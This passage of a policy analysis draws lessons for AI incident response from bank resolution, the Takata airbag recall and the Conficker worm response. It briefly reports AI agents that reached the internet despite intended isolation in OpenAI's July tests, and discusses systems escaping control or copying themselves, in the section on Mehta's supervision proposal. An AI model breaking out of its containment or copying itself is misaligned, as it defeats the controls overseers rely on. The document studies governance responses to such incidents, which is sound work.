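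Data was a separate problem. Lehman's companies had shared computer systems, and Barclays bought many of those systems with the North American business within days of the bankruptcy. Practitioners elsewhere then had to work out what their companies owned and owed from records that belonged to Barclays.

### The common-ownership objection

Both sets of group rules apply only to companies with a corporate link. UNCITRAL defines an enterprise group as two or more enterprises "interconnected by control or significant ownership", and control as the capacity to determine another enterprise's operating and financial policies. The EU's narrower definition covers a parent and the companies it controls.

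The companies behind the Rotterdam wholesaler's agent fit neither definition. The Californian laboratory can cut off the German software firm's access to the model, but it cannot appoint the firm's directors or set its budget or prices. Two rival laboratories that both supply the firm are even less of a group.

Under UNCITRAL's 2012 guide, control can come from contracts, and the substance of a relationship matters more than its legal form. This leaves a little room to treat separately owned companies as a group. A software firm that could not change its product without one laboratory's consent might come close to being controlled by that laboratory, but most firms can switch models. Amazon's investment in Anthropic might count as "significant ownership", which the draft does not define. However, a duty based on ownership would depend on share purchases rather than on a company's ability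 to help stop a dangerous agent.

Ownership matters in insolvency law because a parent company can direct its subsidiaries while the group is healthy. That control ends when a separate practitioner takes over each company, and the group rules replace a small part of the coordination the parent provided. AI supply chains never had a parent. If lawmakers copied the ownership test, it would cover xAI and X in the Grok case, where one owner could already give orders to both companies, but it would miss the case of the wholesaler's agent, where nobody had that power.

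Insolvent companies are also under a court's supervision, whereas companies in an AI incident are normally solvent and run by their own managers. Even within a group, the EU's coordination proceedings do not cover solvent companies. UNCITRAL's draft lets them take part voluntarily but generally does not let a court freeze their property.

### Shared technical dependence instead

Nobody appears to have proposed substituting a technical link for common ownership, so the case for doing so has to start from what the group rules require. Practitioners must share relevant information and consider acting together, and those who join a coordinated proceeding must give reasons if they reject its plan. They don't have to pay one another's debts or follow anyone's orders. Because these duties are light, a weaker justification than common ownership, such as a technical link, may be enough.

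The link would have to be narrow. If using the same model were enough, thousands of businesses would be linked through the three model families that support most of the well-known agents, including many businesses that could do nothing about an incident. A better test is whether a company controls a point where someone can halt the particular agent, or holds information that others need to halt it safely. On that Friday night in Rotterdam, this would cover the laboratory, the software firm, the cloud company, the bank and the wholesaler itself, but not the laboratory's other customers. A rival laboratory would be included only while the agent was sending it requests.

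Several things could justify a duty on this basis. A company that can prevent serious harm with a telephone call or a revoked password can usually do so far more easily than the victims can protect themselves. It has also chosen to connect its product to the others and earns money from doing so. A duty to help in an incident would extend an idea lawmakers have already accepted in Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, under which written agreements will bind suppliers whoever owns them.

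The argument is weakest for suppliers who never chose the connection. A volunteer who publishes a free tool may not know that an agent uses it, and earns nothing from it. An incident duty could reasonably exempt such suppliers, as Article 25(4) mostly does. A bank is a harder case. It may have a contract only with the wholesaler, and it often cannot tell that an agent is making the payments, so it could hardly owe a duty before somebody told it.

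Dependence also doesn't give companies the common interest that holds a group settlement together. The creditors of Nortel's companies all gained from a high price for the patents, whatever their views on how to divide it. The laboratory and the software firm may gain nothing by working together, and each will probably expect to be sued by the wholesaler and to blame the other. If lawmakers copied the insolvency rules' exception for conflicts of interest, both companies could invoke it in almost every serious incident. Lawmakers would have to limit the exception to opinions about fault and require each company to tell the others whether the agent is still running, which accounts it can use and what will happen if someone switches it off.

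Nortel is a better model for handling the money. Its practitioners were able to sell the business while they still disagreed about who owned it, because their agreement promised that nobody would lose a claim by cooperating. A similar rule would let the bank block the wholesaler's payments on Friday night without admitting that it should have blocked them earlier. The companies could stop the agent from ordering more fish first and argue about the cost afterwards.

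## Bank failures: home and host authorities and contractual stays

Courts took more than two years to settle which country would lead the Eurofood insolvency, but the authorities may have only a weekend to deal with a failing bank. A bank lends money for years but owes most of its depositors their money on demand. If depositors begin to doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and even a bank with sound loans can run out of cash within days. An ordinary court-ordered stay would end the run, but it would also freeze the accounts that people use to pay rent and companies use to pay wages. Other banks expecting payments that Monday might then fail too.

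Many countries have therefore taken failing banks out of ordinary insolvency and given them to a resolution authority, often the central bank or a financial regulator. In a resolution, this authority takes control of the bank, keeps its essential services running, and makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses. The main international standard is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. The FSB adopted the twelve attributes in October 2011, after the financial crisis, and has since changed only the attached guidance.

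Under the Key Attributes, an authority should be able to step in before a bank is insolvent, once it has no reasonable prospect of surviving. The authority can dismiss the managers, sell the business without the shareholders' consent, or move the essential parts into a temporary "bridge" bank. It can also carry out a bail-in, which cancels some of the bank's debts or turns them into shares. Where a court must approve such measures, the authority has to plan for the delay. Courts should not be able to reverse a measure taken lawfully and in good faith, but creditors who receive less than they would have in a liquidation are entitled to compensation.

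### Preparing with foreign authorities

A banking group's home authority is in the country where it has its headquarters, and its host authorities are in the other countries where it has branches or subsidiaries. For each of the largest global banks, the home authority and the most important hosts should form a crisis management group, which includes regulators, central banks and finance ministries. According to *FSB Key Attributes*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the requirements for crisis management groups apply only to globally important institutions, whereas most of the standard covers any institution whose failure could endanger the financial system.

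The authorities also sign a cooperation agreement for each bank. It sets out who does what before and during a crisis, how they share confidential information, and when the home authority must consult the hosts. Hosts must also consult the home authority before they act alone. Senior officials should meet at least once a year to review the strategy.

The home authority leads the work on the group's resolution plan. The plan identifies the services that must continue, the order and duration of the steps, the sources of money, and the obstacles. The bank has to keep the necessary information ready, including crisis contact details. Because a bridge bank would still need suppliers such as the company running its computers, the bank's important service contracts must not let suppliers leave on the grounds that it has entered resolution, and must allow a transfer to whoever takes over the business.

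Authorities then test whether the plan could work, including whether payments could continue, whether the bank could produce accurate data quickly enough, and whether cooperation across borders would hold. If the plan would not work, they should be able to make the bank change its structure or business practices while it is still healthy. This power matters because a bank has little reason of its own to spend money on making its failure easier to manage.

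The home authority's lead is weaker than the main practitioner's under the EU's Insolvency Regulation. Host authorities should help a foreign resolution where they can, for example by transferring local property to the bridge bank. But they can still act on their own if the home authority does nothing or takes too little account of the host country's financial stability. The FSB asks them to give notice first and to consider the effects elsewhere. A host authority that fears for local depositors can still hold on to local assets, and doing so early may damage the group most.

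### A short stay on ending contracts

A resolution can also fail because the bank's trading partners end their contracts with it. Large banks hold huge numbers of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something such as an interest rate or a currency. These contracts usually let one side terminate and seize collateral if the other becomes insolvent. Many also contain a cross-default clause, which allows termination when a related company fails, even if the company that signed the contract is still paying what it owes.

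Lehman Brothers' trading partners used these rights in 2008. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017), the terminations were a key driver of the instability that followed. Partners who owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts open and suspended payment, which left the estate with less cash. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they made the collapse worse, because forced sales of collateral push down the price of similar assets that other firms hold.

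The Key Attributes therefore let an authority suspend termination rights for a strictly limited time, such as two business days at most. The stay covers only terminations triggered by the resolution itself. If the bank misses a payment during the stay, its partner can terminate immediately. The authority must also transfer all of a partner's contracts under the same netting agreement or none of them, so it cannot move the profitable ones to a new bank and leave the rest behind.

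A national law can impose such a stay on contracts under that country's own law, but a foreign court might not respect it. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which publishes the standard master agreement for derivatives, illustrates the problem with a British bank (ISDA, 2015). Suppose the bank's parent company enters resolution on a Friday evening. Its US subsidiary is healthy and has a derivatives contract with an American insurer under New York law. A New York court might not recognise the British stay, so the insurer could terminate the contract at once.

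ISDA's solution is a protocol that changes existing contracts between the firms that sign it. By signing, the insurer would agree in advance to respect the British stay, as if its contract were under British law. If the stay lasted one business day, the insurer would have to wait until the end of Monday. If the authority rescued the bank in time, the insurer could no longer terminate on the grounds of the resolution. If the rescue failed, it could terminate on Tuesday. A New York judge would then have to decide only whether the insurer is bound by its own agreement, rather than what effect a foreign government's order has.

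The first protocol followed a request in November 2013 from authorities in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. A 2015 revision covered more types of contract and the resolution laws of those five countries and France. Stays under those laws last either 48 hours or until the end of the next business day. Laws in other countries qualify only if they meet certain safeguards, including a limit of two business days on stays.

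The ordinary US Bankruptcy Code does not stay cross-default rights in these contracts, so the signatories to the 2015 protocol also created a stay by agreement. This stay generally lasts one business day or 48 hours, whichever is longer, and can become permanent if the contracts meet conditions that protect the other side.

| Protocol | Who joined or could join | What pushed them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18 of the largest derivatives dealers | The regulators' request |
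| 2015 Universal | 21 banking groups at launch, 26 global banks by September 2017 | Encouragement from regulators, with binding rules expected |
| 2016 Modular | Any market participant, choosing country by country | Rules on the banks they traded with |
| 2018 US | Any market participant | US rules that took effect in stages from January 2019 |

Joining was voluntary, though the banks knew that regulation was coming. When the first 18 banks agreed to sign, ISDA (2014) announced that regulators had committed to developing rules in 2015 that would bring in more firms. Under the 2015 protocol, if no rule restricted termination rights against a particular signatory by a deadline, which was 1 January 2018 at the earliest, the other signatories could opt out of the stay for that signatory's resolution. By September 2017, ISDA (2017) counted 26 global banks and their affiliates among the signatories.

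Britain adopted its rule in November 2015. The Federal Reserve Board (2017) followed in September 2017, requiring the largest US banks and the US operations of foreign ones to put the stays into their contracts. Signing the ISDA protocol counted as compliance. Banks had one year to amend their contracts with other global banks, 18 months for most other financial firms, and two years for everyone else.

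These rules did not apply directly to the banks' customers, such as insurers and investment funds, but a bank could not keep trading with a customer whose contracts did not comply. JD Supra's *QFC Rule and Resolution Stay Protocol* says customers had to sign or give up further trading with the regulated banks. ISDA made signing easier. Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* (2016) reports that customers could choose which countries' modules to accept, and the US protocol cost $500 to join, according to ISDA (2018).

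No customer had much reason to give up its termination rights alone, since it would have been stuck with a failing bank while its rivals got out. The regulators solved this by binding a few dozen banks that almost everyone needed to trade with. They were also lucky that the industry already used a few standard contracts, which one document could amend together. No bank on the FSB's global list appears to have entered resolution since, so the stay has never been tested in a real run.

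### Fortis: three governments and one bank

Fortis was a banking and insurance group operating mainly in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 2007 it spent about €24 billion on its share of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and a year later it was running out of money. On Sunday 28 September 2008 the three governments agreed to invest a total of €11.2 billion, each in the banking company in its own country.

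The agreement lasted less than a week. Customers kept withdrawing money, and on 3 October the Dutch government bought the group's Dutch operations, including its share of ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion. Belgium then took over the rest of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell three-quarters of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

Fortis's supervisors had known one another for years and had shared information about the group. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, concluded in its 2010 report on cross-border bank resolution that this was not enough. The authorities judged the available information differently and did not feel the same urgency. Because their legal duties were national, they settled on a national solution. Depositors kept access to their money, but Fortis ceased to exist as a cross-border bank.

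The group's shareholders also delayed Belgium's sale. In December 2008 a Brussels appeal court suspended it because they had not voted on it. They rejected the deal in February 2009 and approved a revised version in April. Under the Key Attributes, an authority could have gone ahead without a vote, and any shareholders with a valid claim could have sought compensation afterwards.

### Credit Suisse: a plan that stayed in the drawer

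Unlike Fortis, Credit Suisse had a resolution plan, bonds designed to absorb losses, and a crisis management group in which the Swiss regulator FINMA worked with American and British authorities. When customers began withdrawing huge sums in March 2023, FINMA prepared a resolution that it could have carried out that weekend.

The Swiss government chose a merger instead because the authorities feared that a bail-in would spread panic just after several American banks had failed. On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's other global bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs. An emergency ordinance let the deal proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds. Credit Suisse's borrowing from the Swiss National Bank, partly backed by a government guarantee, peaked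 at about 168 billion francs.

Bondholders sued, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the cancellation lacked a sufficient legal basis. FINMA appealed. The lawfulness of an emergency decision that takes effect over a weekend can remain unsettled for years.

The FSB's review of October 2023 found that the international framework was sound and that resolution had been a workable alternative. The preparation had also helped the Swiss and foreign authorities cooperate during the crisis. But it also found gaps. Switzerland's permanent scheme for publicly guaranteed emergency loans was not yet law, so the government had to create one by emergency ordinance. Legal questions about carrying out a bail-in across borders were unresolved, particularly under US securities law, because turning bonds into shares means issuing shares to American investors. The FSB also wanted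 authorities to prepare more than one option and to communicate better with countries outside the core group.

The FSB was reviewing its own standard, so its favourable verdict warrants some caution. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that years of mismanagement had caused the bank's collapse. It credited the authorities with averting a global financial crisis in March 2023, but criticised the long delay in setting up the loan scheme.

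The merger suggests that an authority with a convenient domestic buyer will be reluctant to be the first to try a bail-in on a global bank, though it does not prove that the plan would have failed. The preparation was still useful because the Swiss government could negotiate with UBS knowing that it had an alternative, whereas the three governments dealing with Fortis had to invent their alternatives during the crisis.

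### A proposal to supervise AI companies like banks

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting bank regulation to frontier AI. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with dangers that build up across an industry, such as many banks holding the same risky assets. The AI equivalent might be a jailbreak that works on several laboratories' models. The proposal covers the systems that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production, which are often more capable and less regulated than their public products.

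A public coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a system was escaping control. It would judge their severity and pass them to specialist working groups with prepared plans for responses such as isolating a network or revoking access. These groups would be independent of the laboratory that sent the report. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the department's AI testing centre assess them. Other countries would have their own coordinators, which would use the same reporting format and agree to recognise one another's work.

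The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither US body has the authority to demand such reports or enforce a response. Mehta hopes legislators would later build on it. The ISDA protocols also moved from voluntary signing to regulation, but the banks already had regulators who could threaten them with binding rules. Mehta also worries that a coordinator could abuse its position, for example by retaliating against a laboratory that had fallen out of political favour. That would be a serious concern for Anthropic, because the bureau that would receive its reports is the one behind the withdrawal of Fable 5.

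Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Under Mehta's proposal, a laboratory would have to apply stricter controls and more testing to riskier systems. One of three measures estimates how much damage a system could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

*C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the system can act, and *R* is how many users and other systems it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. A model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 would score 40. If the laboratory isolated it so that *R* fell to 0.05, the score would drop to 4.

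OpenAI's July tests show a weakness in this measure. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and would presumably have given them a very low *R*, but they reached the internet anyway. Mehta partly addresses this problem by setting a minimum *R* for highly capable models and recalculating the score when a system's reach changes, but someone has to notice the change first. A better estimate would also account for what the agents could reach if their isolation failed.

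Another measure counts hours of expert testing, giving more weight to independent testers with full access. An hour with only ordinary outside access to the model might count a fifth as much as an hour with access to its internals. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta treats the weights as placeholders and has not tested any of the measures in practice.

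Under Mehta's proposal, banks' resolution plans, often called living wills, would become plans for retiring an AI model or shutting it down in an emergency. This part is the most relevant to systems with several owners, because writing such a plan can reveal hidden dependencies. If the German software firm had to plan for losing the laboratory's model, it might discover that its program automatically switches to a rival's model. However, the proposal is mainly about laboratories' internal systems and does not explain how to coordinate a shutdown with a software firm, a cloud company and a bank.

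### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta acknowledges several differences between banks and AI. Auditors can check a bank's assets against its debts, but no comparable accounting exists for an AI model's capabilities. Lenders and investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, which can warn its supervisor of trouble, whereas AI has no such signal. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, while credit booms develop over years. Ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could therefore give false assurance if the underlying numbers are guesses.

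The stay also has a different purpose in banking, where it keeps contracts and services running while the authority finds a new owner. In an AI incident, the urgent task is often to stop something. Copying the bank stay directly could be harmful if it prevented a cloud company from cutting off an agent that was attacking its other customers. A useful AI version would have to forbid other actions for two days, such as deleting logs, restarting the agent or cancelling a service that others need to shut it down safely.

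Regulators could spread such a clause the way they spread ISDA's, by requiring the few laboratories behind many prominent agents to put it into their customers' contracts. The laboratories have less leverage over their customers than the big banks have over theirs, though, because a software firm that dislikes the terms can download an open-weight model and run it itself.

A bank also has a home authority that knows it well and can replace its managers. Each crisis management group is organised around a single bank. The wholesaler's agent in Rotterdam has no headquarters, and its parts could change from month to month. Authorities could form standing groups for the few large laboratories, but they could hardly negotiate a separate agreement for every combination of model, program and server.

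The most serious difference is that AI incident response has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending. A central bank can create money in its own currency and lend it to a bank that is running out. The loan replaces withdrawn deposits, reassures the remaining customers, and gives the authorities time to work on a solution. Credit Suisse's first emergency loans helped it stay open until the weekend. Mehta points out that no authority has a comparable tool for repairing the situation once a dangerous AI system has copied itself or published stolen data.

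A reserve of substitute services could make a shutdown less harmful to the people who depend on the system. A water company that can call in trained staff to control the chlorine by hand can switch off its agent much sooner. A hospital with a tested backup system is less likely to ask to keep a faulty one running. Governments could arrange such reserves in advance and recover the cost from the industry, as the Key Attributes allow for temporary funding in a bank rescue. The reserves would not retrieve the stolen data or find the copies that were still running.

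## The Takata airbag recall: one defect, many manufacturers

Finding every copy of a dangerous product has also been the hardest part of the largest vehicle recall in US history. The Japanese company Takata made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. Competing car makers bought them, so one supplier's defect ended up in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, including BMW, Ford, Honda and Toyota.

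An airbag inflator contains an explosive chemical that should burn quickly but under control. *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2017) explains that Takata was the only major manufacturer to use a form of ammonium nitrate, which degrades over years of heat and humidity. The degraded chemical burns too fast, bursts the canister and throws metal fragments at the people in the car. In 2009 an 18-year-old in Oklahoma died this way after bumping another vehicle in a parking lot.

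### Separate recalls and scarce parts

Honda began the first recall in November 2008. *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2015), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes how the problem kept growing. The companies first blamed a machine at one Takata plant, so Honda recalled only some of its cars, then expanded the recall several times as the explanation changed. Five manufacturers recalled passenger-side inflators in 2013. In 2014, recalls began in the most humid regions and later spread. Takata refused to declare a wider defect in December 2014 and admitted one only in May 2015.

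Twelve manufacturers then needed to replace 23 million inflators. Takata expected to make about 850,000 a month by October 2015. At that rate, the US repairs would have taken 27 months even if no other country had received any parts. By then, three rival suppliers, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF TRW, were providing about 70% of the inflators for Takata's repair kits. But an inflator made for one model generally did not fit another, so suppliers had to set up and test new production lines for cars that were ten years old.

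Before NHTSA stepped in, manufacturers obtained and distributed parts on their own, as Krisher reported for the Associated Press. A company with good supplier contacts could therefore repair newer cars in a cool state while another company's older cars in Florida waited. Manufacturers that joined the recall late had to find production capacity in "an already crowded marketplace", according to NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016).

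### The orders of November 2015

Under the US vehicle safety law of 1966, NHTSA can make a manufacturer speed up a recall if it finds that the work would otherwise probably not finish within a reasonable time, that people would risk serious injury or death, and that more sources of parts would make faster repairs possible. According to Carrier Management (2015), NHTSA had never before used this authority to force the industry to speed up a recall.

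The agency opened its proceeding in June 2015 and asked Takata and its rivals what they could produce and for whom. In September it brought the carmakers together for two days to examine their combined data and work out which cars were most dangerous. Each carmaker then sorted its vehicles by the age of the inflator, its position in the car and the climate where the car had been registered.

NHTSA issued two orders on 3 November 2015. Takata agreed to the first, which required it to pay a penalty, phase out its ammonium nitrate inflators and pay for an independent monitor. The second bound Takata and all twelve manufacturers without needing their consent:

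| Priority group | Vehicles, in general | Enough parts by | Target for finishing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or older, from humid regions, with a defective inflator on the driver's side or on both sides | 31 March 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 2 | Others with a defective driver's inflator, and humid-region cars with the riskier passenger types | 30 September 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
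| 3 | Mostly newer cars with a lower-risk passenger inflator | 31 December 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 4 | Cars with a temporary replacement on the driver's side | No separate date | 31 December 2019 |

The temporary replacements were new Takata inflators of the same defective type. They were safe at first because the chemical takes years to degrade. Installing them reduced the danger quickly, but the owner had to come back for a second repair and the manufacturer had to find a second part.

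NHTSA required each manufacturer to obtain its own replacement parts by the deadline rather than distributing them itself, and its order stated that antitrust law still applied. The competitors could agree on the risks with the regulator present and still negotiate separately with suppliers. AI laboratories worried about antitrust claims could use a similar arrangement, although a regulator's invitation would not protect them if they also discussed prices or release dates.

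The monitor, John Buretta, collected data from the companies and recommended improvements. They had a duty to cooperate with him, but only NHTSA could make binding decisions. NHTSA later complained that some manufacturers were reluctant to give him information, sent owners messages that played down the danger, or had parts in stock without telling the public.

### Ranking risks before anyone knew the cause

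When NHTSA issued the orders, nobody had established why the inflators burst. Ten rival manufacturers had formed a coalition to pay for joint testing, and in early 2016 three research organisations independently traced most of the ruptures to age, moisture and changes in temperature. NHTSA and Takata then agreed to recall all Takata front inflators that lacked a drying agent, in stages until the end of 2019, which brought seven more manufacturers into the recall.

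Waiting for the research would have left the most dangerous cars on the road without a deadline, but a ranking based on incomplete evidence can miss people at serious risk. In December 2015, a driver in South Carolina died when the driver-side inflator in his 2006 Ford Ranger burst. Only the passenger-side inflator was under recall, because 1,900 tests on parts from humid regions had produced no ruptures of the driver-side type. South Carolina was also not on NHTSA's list of humid regions, though the agency later added it, along with California.

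The December 2016 amendment set up twelve priority groups and replaced the single distant target with quarterly targets for newly recalled cars. A manufacturer had to plan to repair 15% of the cars in a group by the end of the first quarter after launch, 40% by the end of the second and 100% by the end of the tenth. A company officer had to certify under oath that there were enough parts. A manufacturer that expected a shortage normally had to request an extension at least 45 days before the deadline. NHTSA granted several extensions. GM, for example, had warned NHTSA in May 2016 that it was having trouble validating a replacement part.

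### Repairs and deaths, 2015 to 2026

The 2018 figures below come from *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (Shepardson, 2018), and the 2020 figures come from *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020). El Cronista's *Takata recall warning* reports NHTSA's 2026 counts of inflators and deaths.

| Date | Manufacturers | Vehicles under recall | Inflators under recall | Progress | US deaths so far |
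|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 12 | 19m | 23m | Best manufacturer 41%, several under 10% | 7 |
| December 2016 | 19 | – | 61m, including scheduled recalls | – | 11 |
| November 2017 | 19 | 34m | 46m | 43% | 13 |
| December 2018 | 19 | 37m | 50m | About 67% | 15 |
| December 2020 | 19 | – | 67m | 79% in groups 1 to 10 | 18 |
| Late 2026 | 19 | – | 67m | 5m to 6m vehicles unrepaired | 28 |

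The manufacturers missed the first big target by a wide margin. Krisher reported that with six weeks left in 2017, they had replaced only about half of the older and more dangerous inflators.

The 79% figure also overstates the share of vehicles repaired. A manufacturer could count an unrepaired car as dealt with if it was at least five years old, had not been registered for three years and appeared in another database as out of service. The figure leaves out about 6 million GM vehicles, which NHTSA added in November 2020 after rejecting GM's argument that they did not need a recall.

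The two counts of unrepaired vehicles in 2026 come from parties with something to promote. CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, put the number above 5 million in February (*225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags*, 2026). Cox attributes a figure above 6 million to NHTSA (*Drivers Urged to Exercise Caution This Thanksgiving*, 2026).

The recall is still growing. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026). The Takata inflators in these vehicles contain a drying agent. None had burst, but tests showed early signs of degradation. Some manufacturers had used inflators of this type as permanent replacements, although NHTSA warned in 2016 that they might need recalling too. A software firm could make the same mistake by replacing a faulty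 AI model with another that shares its weakness.

### What slowed the repairs and what sped them up

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the regulator, NHTSA, may have slowed the recalls between 2008 and 2015 by taking "minimal action" on low repair rates, according to Claims Journal's *Gov’t Report Accuses NHTSA of Inadequate Recall Monitoring* (2018). Replacement parts were scarce until about 2017. After that, the main difficulty was getting owners to bring their cars in for repair.

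More than three-quarters of the recalled vehicles were over ten years old in 2017, and many had changed hands several times. Buretta found that once a recall passed 60% completion, the registration records had the wrong owner information for about half the remaining cars. Many people who received a letter ignored it because it did not seem urgent, and letters were often only in English.

Manufacturers improved their results by contacting owners every month by post, phone, email and text message, in English and Spanish, and telling them plainly that the defect could kill. They bought addresses from insurers and repair shops, offered loan cars and sent mechanics to owners' homes. For the most dangerous cars, they sent people to knock on doors. The monitor held meetings where manufacturers presented their results, and several that had first ignored his advice adopted it after seeing how well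 it had worked for competitors.

After 18 months, the Takata recalls had completion rates more than twice those of other recalls of similarly old cars. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better communication, because parts became easier to get at the same time and Buretta was judging a programme he had helped to run. In one comparison Buretta offers, from early 2017, when parts were less of a problem, the manufacturer that followed his advice most closely raised its completion rate by over eight percentage points more in a quarter than one that largely ignored it. The comparison covers only two companies, but it fits what owners told his researchers.

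### Different timetables in different countries

Other countries set their own timetables. Australia relied on voluntary recalls until February 2018, seven months after a driver died in Sydney. The government then ordered manufacturers to replace all affected airbags by the end of 2020. Several Australian states suspended or refused registration for cars with the most dangerous inflators. From May 2018, Japan refused to pass unrepaired high-risk cars at their compulsory inspection. In France, Citroën began its recall in 2024 with cars in the warmer south. In June 2025, after a death in the northern city of Reims, the government required Citroën to tell all owners of the affected C3 and DS3 models to stop driving them.

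By the end of Australia's compulsory recall, its consumer regulator counted nearly all affected vehicles as repaired or otherwise accounted for. Australia had far fewer cars to repair than the United States, but the threat of losing registration probably also helped. American officials can hardly make that threat nationally, because the states register cars. ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads* reports that on 1 December 2026 the trustee of a fund for Takata victims asked every state to require the repair before renewing a registration.

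No international body appears to have decided which of the world's cars should get parts first. Manufacturers had to tell NHTSA how many parts they intended for the United States and how many for other countries, so that foreign demand would not reduce the American supply. A ranking that covered only US cars could put a car in Minnesota ahead of one in Malaysia, where it is hot and humid all year. At least eight of the 23 known deaths by December 2018 had occurred outside the United States, according to Shepardson.

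### Hosted models and replacement services

A provider that hosts its own AI model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, much faster than a car maker can replace an airbag, because the provider does not need to locate each user.

Disabling an AI model may cut customers off from a service they depend on. Most car owners could keep driving while they waited for a replacement part, although some cars were too dangerous to drive. When Toyota ran short of parts in 2014, its US dealers switched off passenger airbags and warned people not to use that seat. Software built on a disabled model may have no similar way to keep working with reduced function.

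Replacement models could also become scarce. If a laboratory disabled a popular model, thousands of software firms might turn on the same day to the same two or three rivals, which might not have enough computing power to serve them all. Each firm would also have to test its new model, because instructions written for one model do not always work with another.

A regulator could rank customers for replacements, as NHTSA ranked cars, but it would have to weigh the danger of leaving each system on against the harm of switching it off. The Rotterdam wholesaler can order fish by telephone for a week, so the water company whose agent doses the chlorine would get its replacement first. The laboratory may not know what either company uses the model for, so customers would have to register critical uses beforehand.

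### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, which prevents new copies from that source, but it cannot disable the copies people already have. Car makers lost track of millions of owners even though they had registration records. A model developer usually has no list of users, who may have modified the model, renamed it or passed it on. Nobody could calculate a recall completion rate without knowing how many copies there were.

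Car owners who understand the danger also have a reason to get the repair, but a criminal who downloaded a model because its safeguards were weak has good reason to keep it.

A recall could still reach many legitimate users. The developer could publish a corrected version, platforms such as Hugging Face could remove the faulty version and warn people who had downloaded it while logged in, and cloud companies could notify customers they knew were running it. But old versions might come back, as old inflators did. In 2017 an 18-year-old in Las Vegas suffered serious neck injuries from a defective inflator that someone had salvaged and installed in her car during an earlier repair. A platform can recognise an exact copy of a banned model file, but a small change to the file may get past that check.

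A local copy of a model is also useful in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the July attack. A hospital with a local copy would keep it even if a letter from a foreign government led the developer to withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer withhold it, so testing before publication matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

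## The Conficker Working Group: voluntary cooperation against a worm

In early 2009, millions of Windows computers were running copies of Conficker, a worm that spread over networks without anyone having to open a file. A group of volunteers tried to cut the copies off from whoever controlled them. The volunteers could not reach the infected machines to remove the worm, much as the developer of a faulty open-weight model cannot recall copies running on machines it cannot reach.

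### How the worm got its instructions

Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned from the Rendon Group, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The worm infected computers in the British defence ministry, the French and German armed forces, and hospital equipment.

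The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that one person can control remotely. Older botnets contacted a few dozen fixed internet domains for instructions, and defenders had learned to shut those down. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 random-looking domains every day. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the domains and leave instructions there. Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, so they could predict the lists and register the domains first. They could not use the domains to make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only code signed with the author's secret key.

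The author needed one free name, whereas the defenders had to take all of them. Suppose they missed just one name in 10,000. Their chance of getting through a month, or 7,500 names, without a gap would have been slightly worse than even:

$$0.9999^{7500} \approx 0.47$$

The author also kept making the task harder:

| Version | First detected | Domains per day | Top-level domains involved |
|---|---|---|---|
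| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 (.com, .net, .org, .info, .biz) |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 (.cn, .ws and .cc added) |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 | 110, or 116 by another count |

A top-level domain is the last part of a web address, such as .com or China's .cn, and an organisation called a registry keeps the list of names under it. Each machine with version C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If it picked them at random, about 1% of those machines would have contacted any single missed name that day. But machines with version C could also pass code directly to one another, without using a domain.

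### From one firm to thirty organisations

Defenders had tried registering names before. In November 2008 the security firm FireEye registered domain names before the owners of Srizbi, a spam botnet, could do so. FireEye could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the owners regained control of the botnet. The defence against Conficker nearly failed for the same reason. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) says the firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked for financial help from ICANN, Piscitello's employer and the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names.

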